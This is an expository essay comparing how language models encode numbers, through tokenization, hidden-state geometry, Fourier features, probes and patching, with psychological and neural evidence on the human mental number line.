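# Number representations in language models compared with the human mental number line

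## What is compared, and what agreement could mean

Psychologists have long studied how people encode numbers, and AI researchers now study how large language models do it. These models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The best-known idea about human number representation is the mental number line, the hypothesis that people represent numbers as ordered positions along a line. Developers don't build such a line into a language model, but the model has to form some code for numbers because the text it learns to predict is full of prices, dates and sums.

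An adult and a current language model will both answer 72 when asked for 27 + 45, but the evidence suggests that they encode the two numbers differently. People compare numbers as if large ones lay closer together on a mental number line than small ones, and they find two numbers easier to compare the further apart they are. Models' representations show a similar ordering, but they also contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which a plain line does not.

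Correct answers are weak evidence of how a model represents numbers. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager et al., 2025) tested eight frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and found their addition almost perfect. A model's explanation of how it got an answer is no better evidence. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the model was asked for its method, its explanation was the school method of carrying the 1.

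So the comparison has to go inside, and there it matters a good deal what one compares.

### From numerals to hidden states

A numeral is a sign for a number, such as 47 or "forty-seven". A number's magnitude is how large it is. Magnitude is different from the number's other properties, such as 47 being odd and prime, and from the digits in its numeral, 4 and 7. Text does not separate magnitude from these other properties. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) give the example of 911, which is a quantity in some contexts and just a string of digits in others.

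Before a model can process any text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. Each token then gets its own list of values from a lookup table, as Meister (2026) explains in *TokEval*. Model families differ in how they cut digits. Qwen and Llama 2 use one token per digit, while Phi-4 puts up to three digits into one token, according to *LLM-as-Jev* (2026). Newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models also have a token for every number of one to three digits, as Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) note in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*. Here is what the two schemes do to 47 and to 4,700, with strokes between tokens:

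| Scheme | 47 | 4700 | 4,700 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One digit per token | 4 / 7 | 4 / 7 / 0 / 0 | 4 / , / 7 / 0 / 0 |
| Up to three digits, cut from the left | 47 | 470 / 0 | 4 / , / 700 |

A comma in a number changes how the number is split into tokens. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) used commas to force the split to run from the right, and the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then added long numbers more accurately. Without the comma, 4700 begins with the same token as 470, and only the next token shows that the number is ten times larger. If each digit is its own token, there is no token for 47, so the model has to assemble whatever it encodes about 47 from a 4 and a 7.

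Many researchers avoid this trouble by using only numbers that fit into one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give the limits for their three models as 361 for GPT-J, 557 for Pythia-6.9B and 999 for Llama 3.1-8B. This choice is sensible, but it means much of the evidence concerns small whole numbers.

The list of values from the lookup table is only the starting point. The model passes it through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J), and each layer adds something to it:

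state after layer *l* = state after layer *l* − 1 + attention + MLP

Attention brings in information from the current token and those before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on one token at a time. Each adds its output to a running total called the token's hidden state, which is a list of several thousand values in models of this size.

A language model has a hidden state for 47 at every layer, and each one after the input embedding depends on the preceding text, so the model has no single representation of 47. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and order, and took most of their hidden states from three quarters of the way through the layers. Using a different layer or kind of sentence can give different results.

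### Measuring how similar two numbers are

Suppose a hidden state had only two values, and a model encoded the number 1 as (1, 1) and the number 3 as (3, 3). The ordinary straight-line distance between the two states is √8, about 2.8. Cosine similarity measures the angle between them instead:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine between the two states is exactly 1, the highest possible value, because they point in the same direction. If a model encoded magnitude only in the length of its vectors, the distances between them would look like a perfect number line, but their cosines would not show any difference between the numbers.

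Cosine similarity is a common choice for comparing hidden states, and it often also stands in for response time. Psychologists time people as they decide which of two numbers is larger. A hidden state has no response time, so Hu and colleagues use cosine similarity instead, assuming that more similar states correspond to slower comparisons. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call this kind of assumption a linking hypothesis. They warn that a strong fit under one linking hypothesis may weaken or vanish under another.

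One can compare how a person and a model represent numbers by making a table for each, with the similarity of every pair of numbers, and then comparing the two tables. The tables are needed because a person's brain activity can't be subtracted from a model's hidden state. Neuroscientists call this method representational similarity analysis, and *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) describes its use across individuals, species, and brains and artificial networks. The similarities can also come from a system's answers instead of its internal activity. Marjieh and colleagues asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1, which took a million questions per model and cost about $160 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking is useful because one can put the same question to a person, or to a model whose internals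 are closed.

Researchers can examine the hidden states of open models directly with principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which a set of states varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the first two components reduces each state from thousands of values to a point on a two-dimensional plot. The numbers will line up along the first component if magnitude accounts for most of the variation. If something else does, such as the number of digits, they may not line up, even though magnitude is present in a component the plot leaves out.

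A probe is a more targeted tool. It is a simple predictor that researchers train to recover one property from hidden states, typically by weighting each value and adding up the results. They might train a probe to recover the last digit of a number, then test it on numbers it has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains the property in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. For this reason, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tests its probes with interventions on the model.

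### A Fourier spectrum in miniature

Similarities and probes can both miss a regular rhythm, or muddle it with something else. Fourier analysis looks for rhythms directly. Take one value out of the hidden state and write down what it is for the numbers 0 to 7. Say the list comes out as

3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1

with 3 for every even number and 1 for every odd one. This list is an average of 2 plus a wave that goes up 1, down 1, up 1, down 1. The wave repeats every two numbers, so its period is 2. The Fourier transform checks the list against waves of different periods and returns the strength, or power, of each:

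power at period *T* = (1/*N*) |Σ *x*(*n*) e^(−2πi*n*/*T*)|²

where *x*(*n*) is the value for the number *n*, and *N* is the length of the list. At period 2 the exponential is just +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. The sum is 4 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 8, and the power is 8²/8 = 8. At every other period that fits the list the power is zero, leaving aside the constant average. A plot of power against period, the Fourier spectrum, has one spike, and the spike sits at 2.

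A list that tracks magnitude, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, has a power of about 13.7 at period 8, which falls steadily to 2 at period 2 with no spike. In general, slow waves track how large a number is, and fast waves track remainders, such as whether a number is even or what its last digit is. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe this division in GPT-2-XL, after training it further on addition, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. To analyse a whole hidden state, researchers calculate the powers for each value separately and add them up.

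A spike at period 2 in the Fourier spectrum shows only that the average state of the even numbers differs from the average state of the odd ones. If the even numbers also vary widely among themselves, the two groups can overlap so much that no linear probe can tell them apart. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Convergent Evolution* that a linear probe cannot sort numbers by their remainder after division by a given period unless there is power at that period or its harmonics, but that the probe may do barely better than guessing however much power there is.

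### Patching

Unlike these measurements, patching changes the model's internal state while it calculates. Kantamneni and Tegmark first run the model on a problem such as 27 + 45 and save the hidden state for 27 at some layer. Then they run it on a different problem, such as 31 + 45, and replace the state for 31 at the same layer with the saved one. If this shifts the model's prediction from 76 towards 72, the saved state carried information about 27 that the rest of the calculation depends on. They measure the shift as the change in the model's score for 72, and average such changes over 100 pairs of problems.

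Researchers who think that a few patterns describe the code for 27 can also patch in a state rebuilt from those patterns alone, as Kantamneni and Tegmark do with a helix, and measure how much of the effect remains. If most of it remains, that is stronger evidence than a good-looking plot, because the patching tests whether the model can compute with the rebuilt state.

### Three things "the same representation" could mean

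The claim that a language model represents numbers as people do may refer to agreement in behaviour, in similarity or in mechanism. Agreement in behaviour means that the model gives the same answers and makes the same errors as people. Agreement in similarity means that the same pairs of numbers are close together or far apart in both systems. Agreement in mechanism means that both systems use the same parts of their number representations to calculate.

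Two systems can behave the same way while representing numbers differently, as two toy adding machines show. The rod machine stores each number as a rod of that length, and adds by laying two rods end to end and measuring. It is slightly inaccurate, and always gets 7 + 8 wrong. The card machine stores each number as a card with an arbitrary colour, and adds by looking up the two colours in a table. Its builder filled in the table by copying the rod machine's answers, including the mistakes, so the two machines give the same answer to every sum. But in the rod machine 4 is closer to 5 than to 9, while in the card machine every number is equally far from every other.

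Now suppose that each machine stores both a rod and a coloured card but still adds the way it did before. Their stored states are then identical, and so are their tables of similarities, but patching still distinguishes them. In the sum 2 + 3, replacing the rod for 2 with the rod for 4, while leaving the card alone, changes the rod machine's answer from 5 to 7 but leaves the card machine's answer at 5.

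Networks can compute the same function with different hidden states, and not only in toy examples. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for networks that consist only of two layers of weights. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix *W*₁ to make a hidden state, and the second multiplies that by *W*₂ to make the output. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, leaves the output unchanged. The hidden states do change, and unless *Q* only rotates or reflects them, the similarities between them generally change too. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a working network's hidden states in the shape of an elephant. They also found that the same hidden states can support different functions.

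However, when Braun and colleagues required the network to keep working under small random disturbances to its weights, the task largely fixed the table of similarities. Brains are noisy too, so a match between two systems that both have to tolerate noise may reflect a shared solution to a shared problem. That match would still not show that they use the same mechanism. In one experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even, from different inputs, looked less similar to each other than either did to a third network that computed something simpler.

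Some definitions are looser than any of these. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. Rods and coloured cards then qualify, since each always identifies the number, and any task that one code can support in principle the other can too. This definition works well for some purposes, but it is too loose for judging whether a code is human-like, because it would treat a code that gives each number a different arbitrary label as equivalent to a number line.

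People and models can both be tested on their answers, errors and similarity ratings, but the evidence about mechanism is much coarser for people. Damage to one part of the parietal lobe can leave a person able to subtract but not to multiply, which shows that the two operations depend on partly different tissue. But experimenters cannot take the code for 27 from one sum in the human brain and put it into another.

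## The human standard: the number line and knowledge beyond magnitude

Much of what psychologists know about human number codes comes from timing people on easy tasks. In *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, Moyer and Landauer (1967) asked how adults tell which of two digits is larger. People might remember the answer for every pair, count the steps from one digit to the other, or compare the digits much as they compare the lengths of two lines. *Empirical and Theoretical Studies on Number Comparison* describes how Moyer and Landauer showed people two digits and had them press a button on the side of the larger one.

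People compared two digits faster when the digits were further apart, so they were quicker with 9 and 5 than with 6 and 5. Counting can't explain this distance effect, because a longer count should take more time. A stored list of answers doesn't obviously explain it either. People are also quicker to pick the longer of two lines when the lines differ more in length, so the distance effect fits the idea that people turn digits into magnitudes and compare those.

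A formula from research on perception, the Welford function, described the response times well:

RT = *a* + *k* log[*L* / (*L* − *S*)]

*L* and *S* are the larger and the smaller number. The constant *a* covers whatever takes the same time on every trial, such as moving a finger, and *k* is the time that one unit of difficulty costs. Here are four pairs, with natural logarithms:

| Pair | Distance | Ratio | Log distance, ln *L* − ln *S* | Welford term, ln[*L* / (*L* − *S*)] |
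| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 8 and 9 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.12 | 2.20 |
| 1 and 9 | 8 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.12 |

The log distance is how far apart two numbers lie on a logarithmic line, and the Welford term is the part of the response time that changes from pair to pair. (The same figures appear in both columns only because of the digits in this example.) People should be slower to compare 8 and 9, which lie close together on the logarithmic line, than 1 and 9, which lie far apart. The numbers 1 and 2 differ by the same amount as 8 and 9, but people take longer to compare 8 and 9, which is called the size effect. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so 4 and 8 should take exactly as long as 1 and 2. Many psychologists regard the distance and size effects as consequences of this single ratio effect.

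Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, repeated the test with 18 students, who each completed 720 trials covering every pair of digits from 1 to 9. The Welford function accounted for 88 percent of the variation in average response time between pairs. Students responded about 20 milliseconds faster for each extra step between the two digits and about 7 milliseconds slower for each extra unit in their sum.

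Digits with similar values can also look alike, which might slow people down for reasons unrelated to magnitude. *Further insights into the operation of the Chinese number system* measures this visual similarity by taking the digits as they appear on a digital clock and dividing the number of segments two digits share by the number that only one of them has. The digits 5 and 6 share five segments and differ in one, which gives a score of 5, while 5 and 1 share one and differ in five, which gives 0.2. A fair test of the distance effect has to separate visual similarity from closeness in value.

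### Two lines that predict the same errors

People can tell two sets of dots apart at a glance only if the larger set exceeds the smaller by a minimum fraction, called the Weber fraction. This is Weber's law, which also holds for weights, lengths and many other quantities. For adults looking at dots, the Weber fraction is about 0.1, according to *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison* (Garsmeur, Morand and Knops, 2026), so 50 and 55 dots are about as close as most adults can tell apart.

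Weber's law can arise from a logarithmic mental number line, where equal ratios become equal distances, but also from an evenly spaced one. Dehaene (2007) makes this clear with a model in which a set of *n* dots produces a slightly different value on the inner line each time a person sees it. The values follow a bell curve with mean *q*(*n*) and standard deviation *w*(*n*), so *q* describes the spacing of the line and *w* describes the noise.

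On a logarithmic line with constant noise, *q*(*n*) = ln *n* and *w*(*n*) = σ. A person comparing *S* with *L* picks whichever set produced the larger value. The difference between the two values has a mean of ln *L* − ln *S*, which is ln *r* if *r* is the ratio *L*/*S*. Its standard deviation is √2 σ, because both values are noisy. So the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = Φ( ln *r* / (√2 σ) )

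where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns 0 into 50 percent and 1 into 84 percent.

Now take a linear line on which the noise grows in proportion to the number, so that *q*(*n*) = *n* and *w*(*n*) = σ*n*. The difference has a mean of *L* − *S* and a standard deviation of σ√(*L*² + *S*²). Dividing both by *S* gives

P(correct) = Φ( (*r* − 1) / (σ√(1 + *r*²)) )

Again, the result depends only on the ratio. When the ratio is close to 1, so that *r* = 1 + ε for small ε, both expressions inside Φ are approximately (ε − ε²/2) / (√2 σ), and they differ only in terms of order ε³ and smaller.

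Krajcsi and colleagues estimated σ at 0.11 from their students' errors. At that value, the logarithmic line predicts 77.6 percent correct for 8 and 9, and the linear line predicts 77.5. For 4 and 5 the figures are 92.4 and 92.2, and for 2 and 3 they are 99.5 and 99.4. The two expressions diverge as the ratio grows, but at large ratios both predict almost no errors, which leaves almost no difference to measure. Dotan and Dehaene (2016), in *On the origins of logarithmic number to position mapping*, accept that the two descriptions fit behaviour equally well.

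A language model that spaces numbers logarithmically matches only one of two equally good accounts of how people discriminate quantities. In the other, numbers are evenly spaced, and large ones are hard to tell apart only because of noise.

Neuroscientists hoped to decide between the two by recording from the brain. Some neurons respond most to a particular number of dots, and less the further the number is from it. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes such neurons in humans, monkeys and birds. In all three, the neurons that respond most to larger numbers also respond to a wider range of numbers. Nieder and Miller found that a compressed scale best described the neurons in monkeys. In *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law*, Dehaene concluded from this finding that the mental number line seems to be logarithmic.

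I would not call the matter settled on this evidence, since other number neurons in monkeys look different.

In one part of the macaque parietal lobe, some neurons fire more as the number of dots increases, and others fire less. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* found 31 such neurons among 57, and the firing rates of 28 of them varied significantly with both the number of dots and its logarithm. Firing rates correlated slightly better with the number itself in neurons whose firing rose, and with the logarithm in neurons whose firing fell.

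A logarithmic code also faces an objection in principle, which Odic, Knowlton and colleagues (2024), in *Observers Efficiently Extract the Minimal and Maximal Element in Perceptual Magnitude Sets*, take from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel. The logarithm of zero does not exist, so the code cannot represent zero. Adding two logarithms multiplies the numbers, so ln 2 + ln 3 is ln 6, not ln 5. Gallistel's alternative is a two-part format, like scientific notation. One part is a value between, say, 0 and 1, and the other records the scale. If a scene contains sets of 5 to 45 dots, a set of 25 would be halfway, at 0.5, and the second part would hold the width of the range. Such a code covers very large and very small quantities without compressing them.

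If people use this format, they have to find the smallest and largest items first, because everything else depends on the range. Odic and colleagues tested this by showing students several coloured lines for two seconds and asking for the colour of one of them, such as the longest or the second shortest. Students did best on the longest and shortest lines and got worse towards the middle. The advantage for the extremes held with as many as 11 lines, and also for areas and numbers of dots.

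*Zero as a semantic boundary* reports a similar end effect with digits, in which people are quicker if a pair contains the smallest or largest number in the set. But a noisy line can explain at least some of this effect. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, point out that the largest number has a neighbour on only one side, so people have fewer numbers to confuse it with. The objection about addition applies only if people add with the same code they use to compare quantities, and they may well use a different one. The two-part format is a serious rival to the logarithmic line for perceived quantities, but Odic and colleagues did not use numerals in their experiments.

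### Numbers in space

The phrase "number line" also suggests a direction. When people in Europe or America classify numbers by pressing one of two buttons, they respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. This happens even when the task is to say whether the number is odd or even, which doesn't depend on its size. Psychologists call this the SNARC effect (spatial-numerical association of response codes). It is weaker evidence for a mental line than it seems because, as Krajcsi and colleagues note, a person who merely associates "small" with "left" and "large" with "right" would show the same effect without having such a line.

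Some psychologists think the mental number line's left-to-right direction is innate. *Spatial concepts of number, size, and time in an indigenous culture* describes an experiment in which newborns were shown a fixed number of dots, then looked left for smaller numbers and right for larger ones. It also explains that this is hard to follow up in industrialised societies because people there grow up surrounded by rulers, keyboards and pages that run from left to right.

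A more direct way to look for the mental number line is to show people a line with 0 at one end and 100 at the other and ask where a number such as 20 should go. Kindergarten children place the small numbers too far apart and the large ones too close together. *Fast or Slow?* reports that placements become mostly linear between kindergarten and fourth grade. It also mentions another reading of the same data, in which the children may use two straight lines, one for units and a flatter one for tens. Two straight segments joined at a bend can look a lot like a logarithmic curve.

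The best-known results come from the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers above three or so. Dehaene and colleagues found that Mundurukú participants placed numbers in their own language logarithmically, whether or not they had been to school. Participants with little schooling also placed spoken Portuguese numerals logarithmically, while those with more schooling placed them linearly. In the interpretation given in *Money counts*, the logarithmic mapping is universal and the linear one is a product of schooling.

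The same work reports the main objection that placing a number on a line requires a strategy. A person might judge what proportion of the line the number should take up, and errors in that judgement can make the answers nonlinear even if the internal representation of number is linear. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026), in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, take another explanation from Cicchini and colleagues: people mix the current number with the ones they have just seen, which pulls their answers closer together.

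In reply, Dotan and Dehaene point to signs of compression in other tasks, so the case for compression does not depend on the number-line task alone. The Mundurukú results are also hard to explain by strategy alone, because educated participants would have to use one strategy for Portuguese numerals and another for Mundurukú ones on the same line. Perhaps they do so because they know exactly what the Portuguese words mean. But the curve would then reflect how well people know the numerals as much as how they space magnitudes, which is a problem for the logarithmic reading as well.

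Not every culture uses the line in this way. The Yupno of Papua New Guinea have number words well beyond three, but *More linear than log?* reports that Yupno adults placed numbers only at the two ends of the line. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* argues that a number line needs more than order. Finger counting also gives each number a place, but the gap between thumb and index finger is wider than the gap between index and middle finger, although both stand for a step of one.

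Defenders of an innate number sense can answer that the Yupno have a sense of magnitude and lack only a convention for showing it on a line. This seems right, since infants, adults without number words, and many animals can compare quantities approximately. But it also means that Western adults partly learn their evenly spaced number line.

### Digits are not dots

Language models process numerals, so the most relevant human evidence comes from experiments with numerals. But much of the evidence for the mental number line comes from experiments with dots, and people may process dots and numerals differently.

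An approximate magnitude alone does not seem precise enough for what people do with digits. The noise calculation implies that people with a Weber fraction of 0.11 should misjudge which of 8 and 9 is larger more than a fifth of the time. The students in Krajcsi and colleagues' study made errors on only 2.5 percent of all trials, and could tell 8 from 9 with fairly high precision.

Krajcsi and colleagues propose that people store numerals in a network, as they store words, with a node for each number. In their account, the size effect arises because people encounter small numerals more often, which makes them easier to process. They attribute the distance effect to associations with the words "large" and "small". People associate 9 strongly with "large" and 1 strongly with "small", but 5 and 6 are hard to tell apart this way. A formula combining the two effects accounted for 89 percent of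 the variation in response times, compared with 88 percent for the Welford function. Experiments with ordinary digits can't distinguish between the two accounts, because smaller digits are also more frequent.

In one experiment, students learned unfamiliar characters for the numbers 1 to 9 and then compared them. For 14 of the students, every character appeared equally often, and they showed a distance effect but no size effect. For another 13, the character for 1 appeared ten times as often as the one for 9, roughly as in everyday life, and they did show a size effect. If a compressed number line caused the size effect, both groups should have shown it.

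In their 2017 experiment, Krajcsi and Kojouharova tested the distance effect in a similar way. They taught 19 students characters for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, leaving out 4, 5 and 6. On a number line, 3 and 7 are four steps apart. But in a session with only these six numbers, 3 is the smaller one in 60 percent of its comparisons and 7 in 40 percent, the same difference as between any two neighbours, such as 1 and 2. The response times followed the associations more closely than the number line. Treating 3 and 7 as one step apart accounted for 79 percent of the variation in response times, and treating them as four steps apart accounted for 54 percent. Both distances fitted the error rates equally well.

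One reply is that the students may have learned the characters as an ordered list, like letters of an alphabet, and never connected them properly to magnitudes. The 2016 experiment tested whether seeing a new character sped up the response to an ordinary digit of similar value, as it should if the new characters carry magnitudes. In the group that saw all characters equally often, the effect was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, so the experiment does not rule out this possibility.

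Garsmeur and colleagues did not use invented digits. If the distance and size effects both come from the ratio of two numbers, then people with a large distance effect should also have a large size effect. This was true for dots, with a correlation of −0.81 among 44 participants (it is negative only because one effect shortens response times and the other lengthens them). For the digits 1 to 9, the correlation was −0.19, not distinguishable from zero. The results were similar for two-digit numbers, with correlations of −0.65 for dots and −0.01 for numerals among 33 participants. In that experiment, people compared each number with 55. They were slower above 55 than below it with dots, as expected from the size effect, but slightly faster above 55 with numerals.

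However, only 25 of the 44 participants showed both effects significantly with single digits, and among them the correlation was −0.71, almost as strong as for dots. Garsmeur and colleagues suggest that some people may use an approximate magnitude system for digits while most do not. That is a guess based on a subgroup, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that all humans share a single code for numerals.

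Recordings from the human brain suggest the same. Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018), in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, recorded from 585 neurons in nine surgical patients while they did small sums, with numbers from 1 to 5 shown as either dots or numerals. Of these neurons, 16 percent responded selectively to the number of dots and 3 percent to numerals, and only six neurons did both. Kutter and colleagues also trained a classifier, much like the probes used on language models, to read the number from the neurons' activity. It was right 66 percent of the time for dots and 39 percent for numerals, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Its mistakes tended to fall on neighbouring numbers for dots, but hardly did for numerals.

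However, all these neurons were in the medial temporal lobe, and other regions may work differently. *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers* studied seven people and found that one of several brain areas that respond to numbers of dots also responds to numerals, so the separation is probably not complete.

Frequency affects responses to dots as well as numerals. In their 2026 experiments, Krajcsi and Kojouharova changed how often people saw different numbers of dots, and this changed the size effect in response times. But the distance effect stayed the same, and the influence of frequency faded during the session, whereas with digits it is stable. They conclude that frequency is the main source of the size effect for digits, while for dots something extra acts on top of the ratio effect.

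On balance, the approximate number line is well supported for dots. For numerals, the distance and size effects are just as real, but in most people they probably have separate causes. A model that shows both effects with numerals would therefore behave like a person, but the two effects would not be enough to show that it has a compressed line, since they are not enough to show this in people either.

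### What else people know about a number

People may judge 8 to be more like 9 than 3 because 9 is closer, but more like 4 than 9 because 4 and 8 are both even and both powers of two. In 1975, Shepard, Kilpatrick and Cunningham asked people to judge the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 9, presented as digits, words and dots. They used the judgements to make a map that placed similar numbers close together. The map reflected parity (whether a number is odd or even) and powers of two and three, as well as magnitude.

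The four participants in this study were all colleagues or students of Shepard's at Stanford. Murphy, Rogers and colleagues, in *Beyond Magnitude*, suspected that such people were not typical. Earlier work had already shown that the similarities people see between numbers change with age. Miller and Gelman (1983) gave people three numbers at a time and found that kindergarteners and third-graders judged similarity only by magnitude, while sixth-graders and adults also used parity. Jansen, Foushee and Griffiths, in *A new similarity measure to reveal individual differences and growth*, add that the properties people use to group numbers don't always match what they can say about those properties.

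Murphy and colleagues asked 23 undergraduates and 9 graduate students of mathematics or computer science which of two digits was more similar to a third. The instructions mentioned that numbers can be odd or even, large or small, prime, or multiples of three. Each person made 100 choices, which the researchers used to place the digits on a two-dimensional map for each group. For each digit from 1 to 9, they then trained a simple classifier on the other eight and had it classify that digit from its position on the map. In a further experiment, new participants did the same task but were told not to think about magnitude.

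| Group | Magnitude classified correctly | Parity classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-experts, free to use any property | 77% | 0% |
| Non-experts, told to ignore magnitude | 88% | 100% |
| Experts, free to use any property | 44% | 77% |
| Experts, told to ignore magnitude | 66% | 88% |

When free to use any property, the undergraduates relied on magnitude and the experts mostly on parity. When told to ignore magnitude, the undergraduates began to use parity, although they evidently could not stop using magnitude. Among the experts, the same instruction raised the use of multiples of three from 44 to 100 percent, while the use of primes stayed at 66 percent.

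These percentages are less precise than they look, because there were only nine digits. A score of 77 percent means seven correct, and one digit more or less moves the figure by 11 points. The 0 percent for parity is surprising, since guessing should get about half of them right. The method may be part of the reason. If the digit left out is even, the classifier has learned from five odd digits and only three even ones, so with nothing else to go on it will lean towards "odd" and be wrong. The second experiment made clear that the undergraduates knew which digits were even, but they didn't treat this as a reason for calling two numbers similar.

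So there is no single human table of similarities to compare a model with. A model whose similarities reflect parity as well as magnitude resembles people in that respect, though it may resemble mathematicians more than undergraduates. Changing the instructions changed people's map, so changing the prompt might also change a model's.

### Parity and place value

People know some periodic properties of numbers, such as parity, which repeats every two numbers, and the last digit, which repeats every ten. Because ten is even, the last digit determines whether a number is odd or even, so people can tell that 3,748 is even without thinking about its size.

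The first digit of a two-digit number affects how quickly people judge its parity, even though only the last digit determines the answer. Dehaene, Bossini and Giraux (1993) found that people respond faster if both digits are even, as in 48, or both odd, as in 73, than if the digits differ in parity, as in 32 or 45. In *A Mental Odd-Even Continuum Account*, Heubner, Cipora and colleagues (2018) also found this parity congruity effect with spoken numbers, after controlling for magnitude and word frequency. Their results differed somewhat between English, German and Polish speakers. German puts the unit first, as in "five-and-twenty" for 25, so a German listener hears the deciding digit sooner.

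Heubner and colleagues also argue that people treat parity as a matter of degree. Among the even digits, 6 tends to take longer to classify than 4 or 8. Among the odd digits, 1 and 9 took longer than 3, 5 and 7 in the 1993 experiments. This may be because people find powers of two, such as 4 and 8, to be good examples of even numbers, and primes, such as 3, 5 and 7, to be good examples of odd ones. Single digits offer too few cases to be sure, because most of the odd ones are prime. Whatever the reason, the human pattern is not a clean division into odd and even.

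The digits also interfere when people compare magnitudes. People are slower to compare 47 and 62 than 42 and 57, although both pairs are 15 apart. In 42 and 57, the larger number has both the larger tens digit and the larger units digit. In 47 and 62, the smaller number has the larger units digit. Nuerk, Weger and Willmes reported this unit-decade compatibility effect in *Decade breaks in the mental number line?* (2001). On one continuous line, the units digits should make no difference beyond their contribution to the whole number. The effect suggests that people compare tens with tens and units with units, at least in part.

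Garsmeur and colleagues found a case of this with decimals. In some of their pairs, the first decimal digits were one apart, as in 0.49 and 0.51, or 0.48 and 0.56. The second pair should be easier to compare because its difference is larger, 0.08 against 0.02. But on such pairs, people got slower as the difference grew. A larger distance between the last digits helped them, and that distance is 8 in the first pair but only 2 in the second.

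This reversal disappeared when people saw one decimal at a time and compared it with a fixed 0.55. Their response times then mostly followed the overall distance. People can apparently treat a numeral as one magnitude or as a row of digits, and how the task presents the numbers affects which they do.

### Human signatures to test for

| Signature | Example in people | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
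| Distance effect | 1 and 9 are easier to compare than 5 and 6 | With new digits, response times follow order more than numerical distance |
| Size effect | 1 and 2 are easier than 8 and 9 | With numerals, it depends on how often people see each one |
| Ratio effect | 4 and 8 are about as hard as 1 and 2 | Logarithmic and linear lines both predict it |
| End effect | A pair is easier if it contains the smallest or largest number in the set | A noisy line and a two-part format can both produce it |
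| SNARC effect | Small numbers are faster with the left hand, large ones with the right | Associations between words could explain it |
| Compressed placement | Young children give small numbers too much room on a line | It changes with schooling and may reflect strategy |
| Similarity beyond magnitude | 4 and 8 seem alike because both are even | It depends on expertise and instructions |
| Parity congruity | 48 is faster to judge as even than 32 | It varies between languages |
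| Unit-decade compatibility | 42 and 57 are easier than 47 and 62 | Digit-by-digit comparison depends on how the task presents the numbers |

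## Testing models for the distance, size and ratio effects

Response time can't be used to test language models for the distance, size and ratio effects. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) point out in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* that it depends on the length of the prompt and not on its content, so a model takes as long to compare 8 with 9 as to compare 1 with 9. Researchers therefore have to measure something else, and their choice affects what they find.

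### Substitutes for response time

One substitute for reaction time is the similarity of hidden states, where more similar states represent slower comparisons. Similarity gives a graded value for every pair of numbers, even if the model never makes a mistake, and it works for small models that can't follow instructions. But it only measures how a model encodes numbers, not how it decides between them. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) found logarithmic patterns of similarity in both a Llama and a Mistral model, but their Weber fractions were 0.20 and 0.53.

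An effect can also arise in the decision alone. Verguts, Fias and Stevens built a small neural network that represented numbers with even spacing and equal noise. Krajcsi and colleagues explain that such a code can't produce a size effect by itself. The network still showed one when its training included small numbers more often than large ones. *A neural network model of mathematics anxiety* attributes this size effect to the connections between the number code and the response, so similarities within the code would not reveal it.

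A model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the correct answer, reflects its decision when it compares two numbers. Confidence resembles a person's error rate more than their response time. But if the model is almost certain about every pair, its confidence varies too little to show the effects.

Researchers can compare models' accuracy directly with people's, because people make errors too. But current models rarely make mistakes with plain numerals, so researchers have to make the task harder. The errors may then come from the added difficulty rather than from the numbers' distance, size or ratio.

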